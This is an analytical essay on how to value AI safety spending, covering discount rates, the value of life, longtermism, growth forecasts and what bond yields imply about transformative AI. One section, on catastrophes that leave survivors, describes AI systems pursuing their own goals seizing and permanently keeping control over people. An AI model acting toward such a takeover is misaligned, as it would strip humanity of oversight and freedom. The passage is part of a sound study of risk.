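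The returns to safety spending are even less certain than the risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. He models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than twelve months. Meeting the ceiling requires safety research to halve the danger almost six times. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the model's central value, the regulator can't keep both promises, whatever share of computing power goes to safety.

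In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates what AI's customers would give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He models a developer that moves computing power from paying customers to safety research during eighteen months of rapid progress. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in that time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. Customers would be foolish to refuse such a trade, but the estimates depend on inputs from one forecasting group. Gan takes the starting risk from the group's worked example and fits the productivity of safety research to its judgement about how much a more careful approach would help.

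Some economists respond to unknown probabilities by preparing for the worst plausible case, and Lashkari suggests extending the model this way. That would not necessarily favour more spending on prevention, because the worst case might be a high risk that money can't reduce. People who expected that would do better to consume what they have.

Spending on safety is also hard to separate from slowing AI down. In Jones's model, the protection people buy doesn't change the pace of AI development. Lashkari observes that most of the measures experts have proposed would affect development, so whatever people lose by waiting longer for AI's benefits has to be counted against those measures. Cures, for example, could come too late for some people alive today.

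### Can the value of a life be used for a risk that everyone shares?

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small, separate risks. For example, they look at how much extra pay workers require for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger, and most people could not pay a hundred times as much to avoid it out of a single year's income.

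On Jones's assumptions, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth about 1.8 years of consumption if each additional dollar paid reduces well-being by the same amount. With η = 2, each dollar reduces it by more than the last, so someone who had to pay within one year would give up at most 64 percent of that year's consumption. Someone who could pay over ten years would give up about 15 percent a year, not much less than the 18 percent given by the usual method of simple multiplication. That method therefore works reasonably well for large risks if people can spread the payments. It works better still for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which costs about $120 per American a year and reduces the yearly risk of death by an amount that wage studies often cover.

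A different problem is that everyone would die together, whereas a worker who takes a dangerous job expects his family to outlive him. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is simply the death of every individual. If it is worse than that, the sum of what people would pay for their own survival omits some of the value of preventing it, including what they would pay to keep their children, or humanity as a whole, from dying with them.

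An average also hides differences between ages. Jones uses a 40-year-old with forty years to live, who would have thirty left when the danger arrives in ten years. A 70-year-old with fifteen years to live would have five. If both paid the same share of their income, the older person would be paying largely to protect younger people, much as young workers now pay for the care of the old.

### What the world spends now

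Private donors expect to spend far more on AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main donors, lists grants totaling roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. These totals exclude spending by governments and by the AI companies' own safety teams.

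World GDP was $111.3 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The 2026 grants equal about 0.0016 percent of that. Jones thinks most of his scenarios justify spending 1 percent of world GDP on AI safety, which would be more than 600 times the amount of the grants.

The companies' own spending is harder to establish. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't capture the full effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote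 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligent AI. A group of leading researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The total is well below 1 percent of GDP even with a generous guess at the companies' contribution. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP in 2025. If it has since tripled and 6 percent of it goes to safety, that adds 0.18 percent of GDP. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, a threat with more predictable odds.

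Whether people alive today should close the gap depends on what the extra money can do. The $1.8 billion in grants already exceeds the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI safety and governance. On their conservative figures, another billion dollars is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by about one in 650,000. Spending 1 percent of US GDP, about $280 billion, for one year would have to lower that risk by one in 2,300 to be worth its cost.

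## The case that survival is not an income transfer

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, justifies safety spending mostly by what it does for people alive now. Longtermists and many other philosophers answer the case against sacrifice more directly. They accept that an extra dollar will do rich descendants little good, but argue that it still matters whether those descendants get to live. The Ramsey rate measures the value of small additions to consumption on a path that people survive to enjoy, whereas extinction ends the path.

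### What extinction would destroy

A project that gives someone b extra dollars of consumption in t years adds

u′(c) × b × e^(−δt)

to total well-being, where u′(c) is the well-being that one more dollar provides. Growth raises c and lowers u′(c), which is where the term ηg in the Ramsey rule comes from. An extinction T years from now would cost

∫ N(t) × u(c(t)) × e^(−δt) dt, from t = T onwards

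where N(t) is the number of people who would have been alive. Each of them loses all of u(c), which rises with consumption. Only δ still discounts the loss.

This calculation depends on a number that doesn't affect the Ramsey rule. With η = 2, the well-being function used so far is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, as if nobody's life were worth living. Adding a constant corrects this without changing the value of an extra dollar. If today's average consumption is 1 and u(c) = 5 − 1/c, a life is worth living when consumption is above a fifth of today's average. A year of life at the average is then worth four years of consumption, close to the 4.5 that Jones's figures imply.

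| Growth over the next 20 years | Value of an extra dollar then, relative to now | Value of a year of life then, relative to now |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 0.000006 | 1.25 |

Growth that makes an extra dollar almost worthless also makes a year of life somewhat more valuable. A different constant would change the size of this increase but could not turn it into a decrease, as long as life today is worth living.

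Suppose the population stays constant and extinction would come in twenty years. With 10 percent growth and Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, the loss equals about 4,900 years of today's consumption per person. With 2 percent growth it is about 4,870, so the speed of growth hardly matters. If δ is 1.5 percent, the figure Nordhaus used, the loss drops to about 250 years. Lowering the chance of this extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth 4.9 percent of a year's consumption at Stern's δ and 0.25 percent at Nordhaus's.

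The dispute over δ, which hardly matters for ordinary benefits in a boom, decides almost everything when survival is at stake.

### Should later well-being count for less?

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, ask whether we should save one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now, if nothing else differs. It seems clear that we should save the two. But if δ is above about 0.8 percent a year, saving the one counts for more.

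Opposition to pure time preference (δ) extends well beyond utilitarians like Ramsey. Rawls also rejected it, as does Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism, who argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe the consensus against it among moral philosophers as almost universal. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic economists who specialise in discounting, 38 percent agreed that δ should be zero.

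A common defence of a positive δ is that people are impatient and a government should respect what they want. This argument works better within one life than between generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out that if satisfying preferences is what matters, someone's wish to have good things sooner counts, however irrational it is. But that wish concerns the person's own life. When one generation's impatience reduces the weight given to another's welfare, the people harmed never had that preference.

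*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) examines two other reasons the economist Kenneth Arrow gave for discounting later generations. One is a logical argument by Tjalling Koopmans, which Arrow accepted, that no satisfactory way of ranking infinitely long futures can treat every generation equally. Chichilnisky and her co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that humanity will probably end at some point, so that the expected number of people who ever live is finite, and that no one's well-being can be unlimited. A planner can then add up expected well-being, discounting only for the risk of extinction, as Stern did.

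This solution may fail in the world Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, where humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Unless the population dwindles or something else eventually ends humanity, the expected number of people is infinite and Koopmans's problem returns.

Arrow's other reason is that, on his assumptions, the best policy with no time preference (a zero δ) would be to save at least two-thirds of income, which he thought an unacceptable strain on the present generation. Whether a discount rate is the right way to prevent that strain is a separate question from whether later well-being counts for less.

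### Caring more about our own children

The best argument for a positive δ may be that people can reasonably care more about those close to them. Mogensen defends a version of this, which he calls discounting for kinship, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* He cares more about his wife than about other people without believing she has a higher moral status. Parents may likewise put their children first, and care about their grandchildren less than their children but more than strangers. Since later descendants are usually more distant relatives, concern for them can fall with time, even though time itself isn't the reason.

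Parfit dismissed the idea in about a page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and that passage reappeared in a 1992 essay with Cowen. He thought special relationships make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they seem to make a great difference. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one person, but not if that person were their own child.

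Parfit also objected that family ties add to the concern we owe everyone, so a descendant whose ties to us have faded should still count as much as a stranger alive today. A constant δ breaks this rule. Mogensen calculates that at 1.5 percent a year, one of us would count as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now, and hence as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He concludes that δ must fall towards zero over time. A falling rate means later generations will disagree with our plans, but he sees nothing irrational in that, because they are different people with different families.

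Another difficulty is that, for any given person or country, most future people will not be their descendants. Mogensen suggests that for global problems, including risks from AI, present humanity as a whole can be partial to the next generation as its children. He leaves open exactly who belongs to this collective and how it could have reasons that none of its members has.

Kinship of this sort can reduce the loss from extinction but can't make it small. Suppose the present generation counts ten times as much as strangers do, and this advantage fades over the next few centuries. Everyone born after that counts a tenth as much as we do. The loss of 4,900 years of consumption per person would then fall to no less than 490, still about twice the result with Nordhaus's constant δ. Beard and Kaczmarek would go further, because they think equality and the contingency of future people's existence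 are also reasons for concern to decline with time.

### How much the future could weigh

Greaves and MacAskill show what the argument implies if δ is zero. They defend strong longtermism, the view that in today's most important decisions, effects more than about a century away matter most. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion, or 10 billion per century for a million years. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they think $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. That would lower the probability of such a catastrophe by one in 100,000 and save a billion lives on average, at a dollar each. Bed nets against malaria, their benchmark for helping people now, save a life for about $4,000.

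They call a zero δ nearly essential to the argument, and the calculations support this. With a δ of 1 percent, the 100 trillion lives count for about as much as 10 billion lives today, and the AI spending costs $10,000 per life saved. Bed nets are the better choice if δ is above about 0.4 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the guesses about AI. If the risk were 0.001 percent and the billion dollars removed only 0.001 percent of it, each life would cost $100,000. Greaves and MacAskill think estimates this low would be unreasonable but accept that others disagree. When they wrote, the main foundation in the field was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk. Donors now give far more, and if they funded the most effective projects first, another billion dollars will achieve less.

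Greaves and MacAskill recount an earlier version of the argument, which Nick Bostrom made in 2003. He argued that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Each year of delay wastes the energy of stars that could have supported people, but this loss is relatively small because the stars will last for billions of years. If a settled future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while one percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected value by a hundredth. It would therefore be worth waiting ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

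In this comparison, speed affects only when the good future begins. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speed can also make that future more likely to begin at all, because society spends less time at dangerous levels of technology. If they are right, someone who accepts Bostrom's priorities should often favour faster growth for the sake of safety. The comparison still rules out accepting more extinction risk merely to become rich sooner.

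### Why a rich average can mislead

Shulman and Thornley fear that such arguments would justify almost any sacrifice, and Nordhaus raised the same objection against Stern. Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently lower consumption per person from $130,000 to $129,870, starting two centuries from now. He calculated that Stern's method would justify cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to prevent it.

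Rendall agrees that nobody owes this sacrifice, but he doubts that discounting explains why. Raising the discount rate from 1.4 to 4 percent removes the obligation only for a population of ordinary size. If 108,000 times as many people would benefit, the sacrifice would be required even at 4 percent, and even to prevent a loss lasting a single year. He proposes that people may refuse to make themselves much worse off for others who will be much better off *in any case*, however many others there are.

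The words "in any case" are important. Suppose a hospital's computer error gives Bill a treatment that spares him a thousand days of severe pain. The same money would have bought chocolates for ten million healthy strangers. Bill need not report the mistake. But suppose the chocolates contain a vaccine, and there is a 1 percent chance that a virus will mutate and kill all ten million strangers unless they are vaccinated. The strangers are still much better off than Bill on average, but his silence would lead to 100,000 deaths on average. If the virus does mutate, the victims gain nothing from having been likely to live well.

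Rendall calls it an ecological fallacy to treat everyone in a group as if they matched its average. Schelling had warned against this when he distinguished the future poor from the future rich, and Rendall extends the warning to possible futures. If there is a small chance that most people will be poor, the average across all futures is no reason to discount what would happen to them in that case.

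An AI boom would make this mistake serious. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that consumption grows at 10 percent for twenty years and a 1 percent chance of a collapse that leaves people with a quarter of what they have today. Average consumption is still 7.3 times today's. With η = 2 and no impatience, a planner who used the average would value a dollar in twenty years at 1.9 cents. Valuing it in each future and then averaging by probability gives 17.8 cents, nine-tenths of which comes from the collapse. If the chance of collapse were 10 percent, a dollar in twenty years would be worth $1.62 today. The discount rate would then be negative, a possibility that Chichilnisky and colleagues raise for a world made poorer by climate change.

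Some philosophers conclude that growth is the wrong basis for discounting the most important long-term costs, because the Ramsey rule's assumptions do not hold for those costs. Climate change would be surprisingly mild if it only left rich people with slightly fewer ordinary goods. These critics would therefore list lost income, lost nature, harm to the poorest, deaths and the risk of global catastrophe separately, and decide openly how much people today should have to sacrifice for future generations.

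A separate list prevents an analyst from discounting a catastrophe as if it were lost income. But governments still have to choose between the items on the list, and any choice implies how much of one they would give up for another. Gollier's methods of adjusting for scarce goods and averaging over possible futures address several of the same problems within the usual framework, but neither accounts for the loss of the people themselves.

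### People who never exist

Many people doubt that there is any such loss. On a person-affecting view, an act can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out in 2046, a woman who would have been born in 2100 does not suffer, miss her life or end up poorer than anybody. Greaves and colleagues summarize the view as a concern for improving lives but not for creating good ones. People who hold it can regard extinction as terrible for its victims without counting as a loss the trillions of people who would have come later.

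Someone with forty years left to live loses twenty of them if extinction comes in twenty years. With 10 percent growth, those years are worth just under 100 years of today's consumption, about 2 percent of the 4,900 years in the earlier sum, which counted everyone who would have lived. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would then justify spending about 0.1 percent of one year's consumption instead of 4.9 percent.

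The remaining benefit is roughly what Jones, and separately Shulman and Thornley, set out to measure. Descendants' wealth still doesn't shrink it, because those who die lose whole years of life rather than a little income. But it is limited enough that other causes, such as curing diseases, can compete with it. Speed also becomes more valuable on this view, because people alive today benefit from new medicine only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom examined this trade-off again in 2026.

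Rendall's argument cannot justify counting extinction as a loss on the scale that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, because it concerns people who live and are poor, and nobody in an extinct world is badly off. That view requires believing that it is good for happy people to come into existence and that future lives will be good on average. Neither belief follows from setting δ at zero. A person can hold that everyone who ever lives matters equally and still think there is no duty to make sure that more people live.

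### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could prevent a good future without causing extinction. AI systems pursuing their own goals might take control and permanently suppress people, or a dictatorship that develops superintelligence first might use it to dominate the world. In both cases, huge numbers of people could still be born, along with AI systems whose welfare might matter too, and all of them might live badly.

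The formula for extinction also covers these cases if the loss is the difference between the well-being people would have had and the well-being they get. Consumption here is the broad measure that includes freedom and safety. If the regime leaves people with the equivalent of a quarter of today's consumption, u(c) is 1 instead of nearly 5, so each year is about 80 percent as bad as a year of extinction. If it leaves them with a tenth, u(c) is −5, which means life is no longer worth living, and each year is twice as bad as a year of extinction.

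An economy run by AI systems might grow at 30 percent a year while the people living in it received none of the gains. That growth would then be no reason to discount their losses.

Person-affecting views are a weaker objection to this case than to the case against extinction, since there will be a large population either way. But a takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. On the narrowest version of the view, the two populations cannot be compared, and the regime's victims have no complaint that things could have gone better. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes the narrow version implausible. Wider versions pair people in one future with people in the other and compare their welfare, which generally makes the takeover very bad.

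The size of the loss also depends on how long the regime would last. If it had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it would survive for a century on average, and preventing it would be worth far less than preventing something permanent. Past dictatorships have been vulnerable to revolts, coups and the deaths of their leaders. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI could remove all three weaknesses, with automated police and soldiers to put down opposition and a machine successor that never ages. They don't estimate how likely such a regime would be to last.

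## How fast growth will be and how little extra income is worth

Growth barely reduces the value of preventing extinction, but it can make the present value of ordinary future income almost zero. Under the Ramsey rule, most of the discount rate on that income is η times the growth rate, g. Most examples so far set η at 2 and g at 10 or 30 percent. Both values are uncertain, and because the rule multiplies them, an error in one magnifies an error in the other.

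### From 30 percent to 3.5

In 2021, the researcher Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 percent a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the figure is based on growth having sped up roughly tenfold with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI that could do every task might speed it up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that society could accumulate AI workers as it accumulates machines. If AI can replace most human labour, they put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent.

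A large survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), produced much lower numbers. It collected forecasts for the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They forecast the growth they expected, then growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days.

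Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. The other groups' medians were between 2.4 and 3 percent. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expects 5.3 percent. The AI experts' typical upper estimate, which they thought growth had a one in ten chance of exceeding, was only 9.3 percent.

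*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, includes the economists' written reasons. They pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because no past economy could build AI workers.

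The survey is good but limited evidence of what economists expect. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished it, and the answers predate most of 2026's progress in AI. But the respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, so faster progress alone might not have changed their minds much.

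A second study shows how much growth forecasts depend on that step from capabilities to output. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of office and professional work. Growth reaches 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year by 2030 in their three scenarios, and they don't estimate how likely each one is. They also asked nearly 11,000 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. Using those answers in the model gave a median of 5.3 percent growth by 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

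The table shows the discount rate that each figure would imply if it lasted for twenty years, with δ = 0 and η = 2.

| Source of the growth figure | Growth | Discount rate | Present value of $1 million in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' median forecast | 2.5% | 5% | $368,000 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 7% | $247,000 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 10.6% | $120,000 |
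| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 30.8% | $2,100 |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 60% | $6 |

These are forecasts of total GDP, but the Ramsey rule uses growth per person. If the population grows by 0.5 percent a year, each discount rate in the table is one percentage point lower.

The economists' figures would considerably weaken the case against sacrificing for richer descendants. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the case is about as strong as the US government's old standard rate made it. A modest chance of a real boom makes little difference. Suppose there is a 14 percent chance that growth reaches 30 percent, and otherwise it stays at 2.5 percent. The average present value across the two futures is $316,000, the same as at a steady discount rate of about 5.8 percent. The chance of a boom would have to be 63 percent for the twenty-year rate to reach 10 percent.

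Korinek and colleagues expect data to narrow the range soon. Nearly all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027 and comes from measurable things, such as the share of tasks AI can do, how many firms use it and how much time it saves. Growth of more than 5 percent in 2029 would be hard to explain under their modest scenario, since growth in the best year of the dot-com boom was only 4.7 percent. The sceptical economists would have strong evidence for their view if growth were near 2.5 percent in an economy full of AI systems that outperform people.

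### When consumption lags behind GDP

During an investment boom, an economy can grow quickly while its people consume little more than before. Suppose GDP grows at 10 percent for ten years while investment rises from 20 to 40 percent of output. GDP ends up 2.7 times as large, but consumption only doubles, growing about 7 percent a year. With η = 2, a million dollars at the end of the decade is worth $240,000 today, rather than the $135,000 calculated from GDP growth.

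The shift towards investment has already begun. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4 percent of US GDP. Some of this money goes to warehouses or to facilities abroad. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025.

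In a faster boom, the lag could be severe. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital and 32 percent more output by 2030 than it would without AI. If capital is normally worth about three years of output, building the extra capital takes about 1.7 years of output. Even if GDP had been 32 percent higher since mid-2026, the extra output would total only 1.1 years' worth. Unless foreigners lend the difference, people would for part of the boom have to consume less than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues don't model saving, so they don't show who would give up this consumption.

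The Ramsey rule would then give a low or negative discount rate for benefits that arrive in those years, even though GDP was growing at record speed. The rate would go up later, once the new factories and data centres began to supply consumers and investment stopped rising as a share of output.

Average consumption could also rise while a large group of people does not benefit from the boom. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital, and total wages are only 0.5 percent higher than without AI. Office and professional workers earn 11.5 percent less per job and hold fewer jobs. Growth would therefore be little reason to discount a benefit that went to those workers. National accounts already report consumption separately from GDP, and household surveys can show whose consumption is rising, so a government that uses the Ramsey rule need not rely on the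 headline growth figure.

### What bond prices reveal

Interest rates offer a check on growth forecasts because investors have money at stake. Chow and colleagues argue that both hopes and fears about AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer, and they also have less reason to save if they expect to die soon. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, with η = 1 and 1 percent impatience, the real rate would be 31 percent.

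To test the link, Chow and colleagues compare interest rates with professional forecasts across 89 countries. Real rates tend to be higher where and when forecasters expect faster growth. But rates can be high either because investors expect abundance or because they expect disaster. With η = 2, half a percentage point of additional growth raises the real rate as much as a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, though the two have opposite implications for safety spending.

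Unexpectedly, news about AI has so far lowered interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the returns that buyers of these bonds lock in, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

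The drop came mostly around the 17 releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around the other 13. Across all releases, the drop within 15 trading days would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.04 on their main test, after correcting for the number of bonds examined). The corrected result over 30 days is weaker (p = 0.13).

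In a simple model with η = 2, the average release would mean that investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors might instead have become less worried about extinction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones maturing on the same day. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price.

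Andrews and Farboodi doubt that investors became so much gloomier about growth, and they discuss several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds fall behind. In a model by Maresca that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.
- The wealthy save more of their income than others do, so a boom that favours them could increase the supply of savings.
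- Faster growth would make the US government's debt easier to repay, so investors might accept a lower yield on it. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no lasting change around the releases.

Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier draft of the paper, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This may be because investors expect open models to spread the gains to more people, including those who buy bonds. If so, evidence on who consumes more as AI improves would do more to settle the matter than further tests of bond prices.

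### Seven percent growth and half a point of interest

Wachter and Wachter start from companies' investment rather than from bonds. They assume that the big technology firms don't expect to lose money on the data centres they are building, and calculate that AI's productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the cost. They then allow for further jumps of the same size, using industry forecasts up to 2030 and share prices after that. Expected growth is about 7 percent a year once AI dominates the economy, but the risk-free interest rate rises only from 3.63 to 4.16 percent.

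The risk-free rate rises so little because the growth comes from rare jumps. Each year there is a 4 percent chance that AI productivity rises by about 170 percent, and otherwise it doesn't rise at all, so the average increase is 6.8 percent a year. A risk-free bond pays the same whether or not a jump occurs. Investors value it mainly for the long stretches without a jump, when they are poorer than the average forecast implies, and their demand keeps its interest rate low. Shares pay off most after a jump, when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least, so investors demand a higher return to hold them. For simplicity, Wachter and Wachter let consumption jump by less than productivity, which adds 3.7 points to expected consumption growth. The expected return on the economy's total wealth also rises by 3.7 points, but only 0.5 of them come from a higher risk-free rate, while 3.1 are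 compensation for risk.

The same reasoning applies to public projects. With δ = 0 and η = 2, applying the Ramsey rule to average growth of 6.8 percent gives a discount rate of 13.6 percent, so $1 million in twenty years is worth $66,000 today. But if that growth comes from a 4 percent yearly chance of becoming 2.7 times richer, and consumption is otherwise constant, the $1 million is worth about $495,000 today, averaged across the possible futures, and the discount rate is only 3.5 percent. Bigger jumps could never raise the rate much above 4 percent, because each year there is a 96 percent chance that consumption stays the same and a dollar keeps its full value. A forecast of fast average growth therefore justifies a high discount rate only if the growth is fairly certain.

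The 7 percent estimate assumes that the technology firms are investing sensibly. If they have invested too much, out of optimism or fear of their rivals, their spending is weak evidence about future productivity. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the paper covers only the upside of AI and not its dangers. Company accounts will provide a test of whether the investment was sensible, because the firms cannot keep spending a trillion dollars a year for long without matching revenue.

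### Real yields at the end of 2026

Long-term real yields rose in 2026, even though they had tended to fall around model releases. Ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds paid 2.95 percent above inflation in early December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), and thirty-year ones paid about the same in late September (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) showed in September that most of the rise in ten-year rates since February had come from real rates rather than expected inflation.

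These yields are far below the 20 percent we would expect if investors were certain of 10 percent growth. With η = 2 and 1 percent impatience, a real rate of 2.95 percent corresponds to steady growth of only about 1 percent. But the yields are consistent with a sizeable chance of a boom. If the ten-year real rate would be 2 percent without AI, an 11 percent chance that growth will average 10 percent over the decade would by itself raise it to 2.95 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise it to about 7.4 percent.

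Other causes could equally explain the whole rise in real rates. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, points out that new technologies can raise real rates by making firms compete for money to invest. In that case, today's spending on data centres would raise rates whether or not it pays off. Heavy government borrowing could have a similar effect. It would be better evidence that investors expect to be rich if real rates kept climbing after the construction boom ended and forecasts of consumption also rose.

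### How researchers estimate η

Researchers estimate η in three main ways. The most direct is to ask people, usually experts, how much they would take from one person to give to a poorer one, as in the example of John and Croesus. The economists who argued over the Stern Review did this informally and favoured values from 1 to 4.

A second method infers the value from income tax. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. Then

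η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 30 percent of their income in tax and 40 percent on the last dollar earned, η is 1.43. If the rate on the last dollar is 50 percent, η is 1.94. Under a flat tax, η is exactly 1. The weakness of this method is that real tax rates also reflect lobbying, elections and worries about discouraging work.

The third method estimates η from how people save. When interest rates rise, people have a reason to consume less now and more later, but the faster extra consumption loses its value, the less they will want to shift. If raising the real interest rate by one percentage point makes people's consumption grow half a point faster, η is 2. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually set this response between 0.2 and 2, which means that η is between 0.5 and 5. This method measures only how people want to spread consumption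 over their own lives.

Over such a range, η matters as much as growth does. At 10 percent growth, η = 0.5 gives a discount rate of 5 percent, the same as the economists' 2.5 percent growth with η = 2. With η = 5, the rate is 50 percent, and a million dollars in twenty years is worth $45 today. Most policy studies use an η between 1 and 2, but even across that range the present value falls from $135,000 to $18,300. If η = 1 and η = 2 are equally likely, the average is about $77,000, which corresponds to an η of 1.28. As with growth, uncertainty about η moves the answer towards the lower discount rate.

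### People ten or a hundred times richer

All three methods estimate η from fairly ordinary differences in income. Savers respond to changes of a few percent a year, and most taxpayers' incomes are within a factor of ten of one another. Twenty years of explosive growth could make the average person seven to 400 times richer, and over that range a small error in η can greatly change the estimated value of extra income. For someone a hundred times richer, an extra dollar is worth one ten-thousandth as much if η is 2 and one thousandth as much if η is 1.5.

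η also may not stay the same as people get richer. If it is 2 for the first tenfold rise in income and 1 for the next, a dollar to someone a hundred times richer is worth a thousandth as much as a dollar to someone today, which is ten times what it would be worth if η stayed at 2. η could instead rise if people eventually have nearly everything they want.

We can learn something from people who are already ten times richer than average, but the economy they live in is not ten times richer. They can hire cleaners and drivers because other people earn much less, and they can buy only what has been invented so far. Their descendants might find more to spend money on. Chow and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell showing that new products can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become.

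Suppose people divide their spending equally among N kinds of goods, with N = 1 today, and each kind has the usual diminishing marginal value. An extra dollar is then worth (c/N)^(−η). With η = 2, someone who consumes ten times as much gets a hundredth as much value from a dollar if the range of goods stays the same, but a twenty-fifth as much if it doubles. If there are ten times as many kinds of goods, the dollar loses none of its value. AI that speeds up invention could raise N as well as c, in which case the Ramsey rule with a constant η would discount the future too heavily. To check whether new goods have this effect, researchers could measure what share of their income rich people spend on things that did not exist a generation earlier, and how much money they would accept to give them up.

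Rivalry can have a similar effect on individuals. If people mainly want to keep up with their neighbours, a dollar stays just as valuable to each of them when everyone grows richer together. But society still has no reason to save for them, because a project that makes everyone a dollar richer puts nobody ahead of their neighbours.

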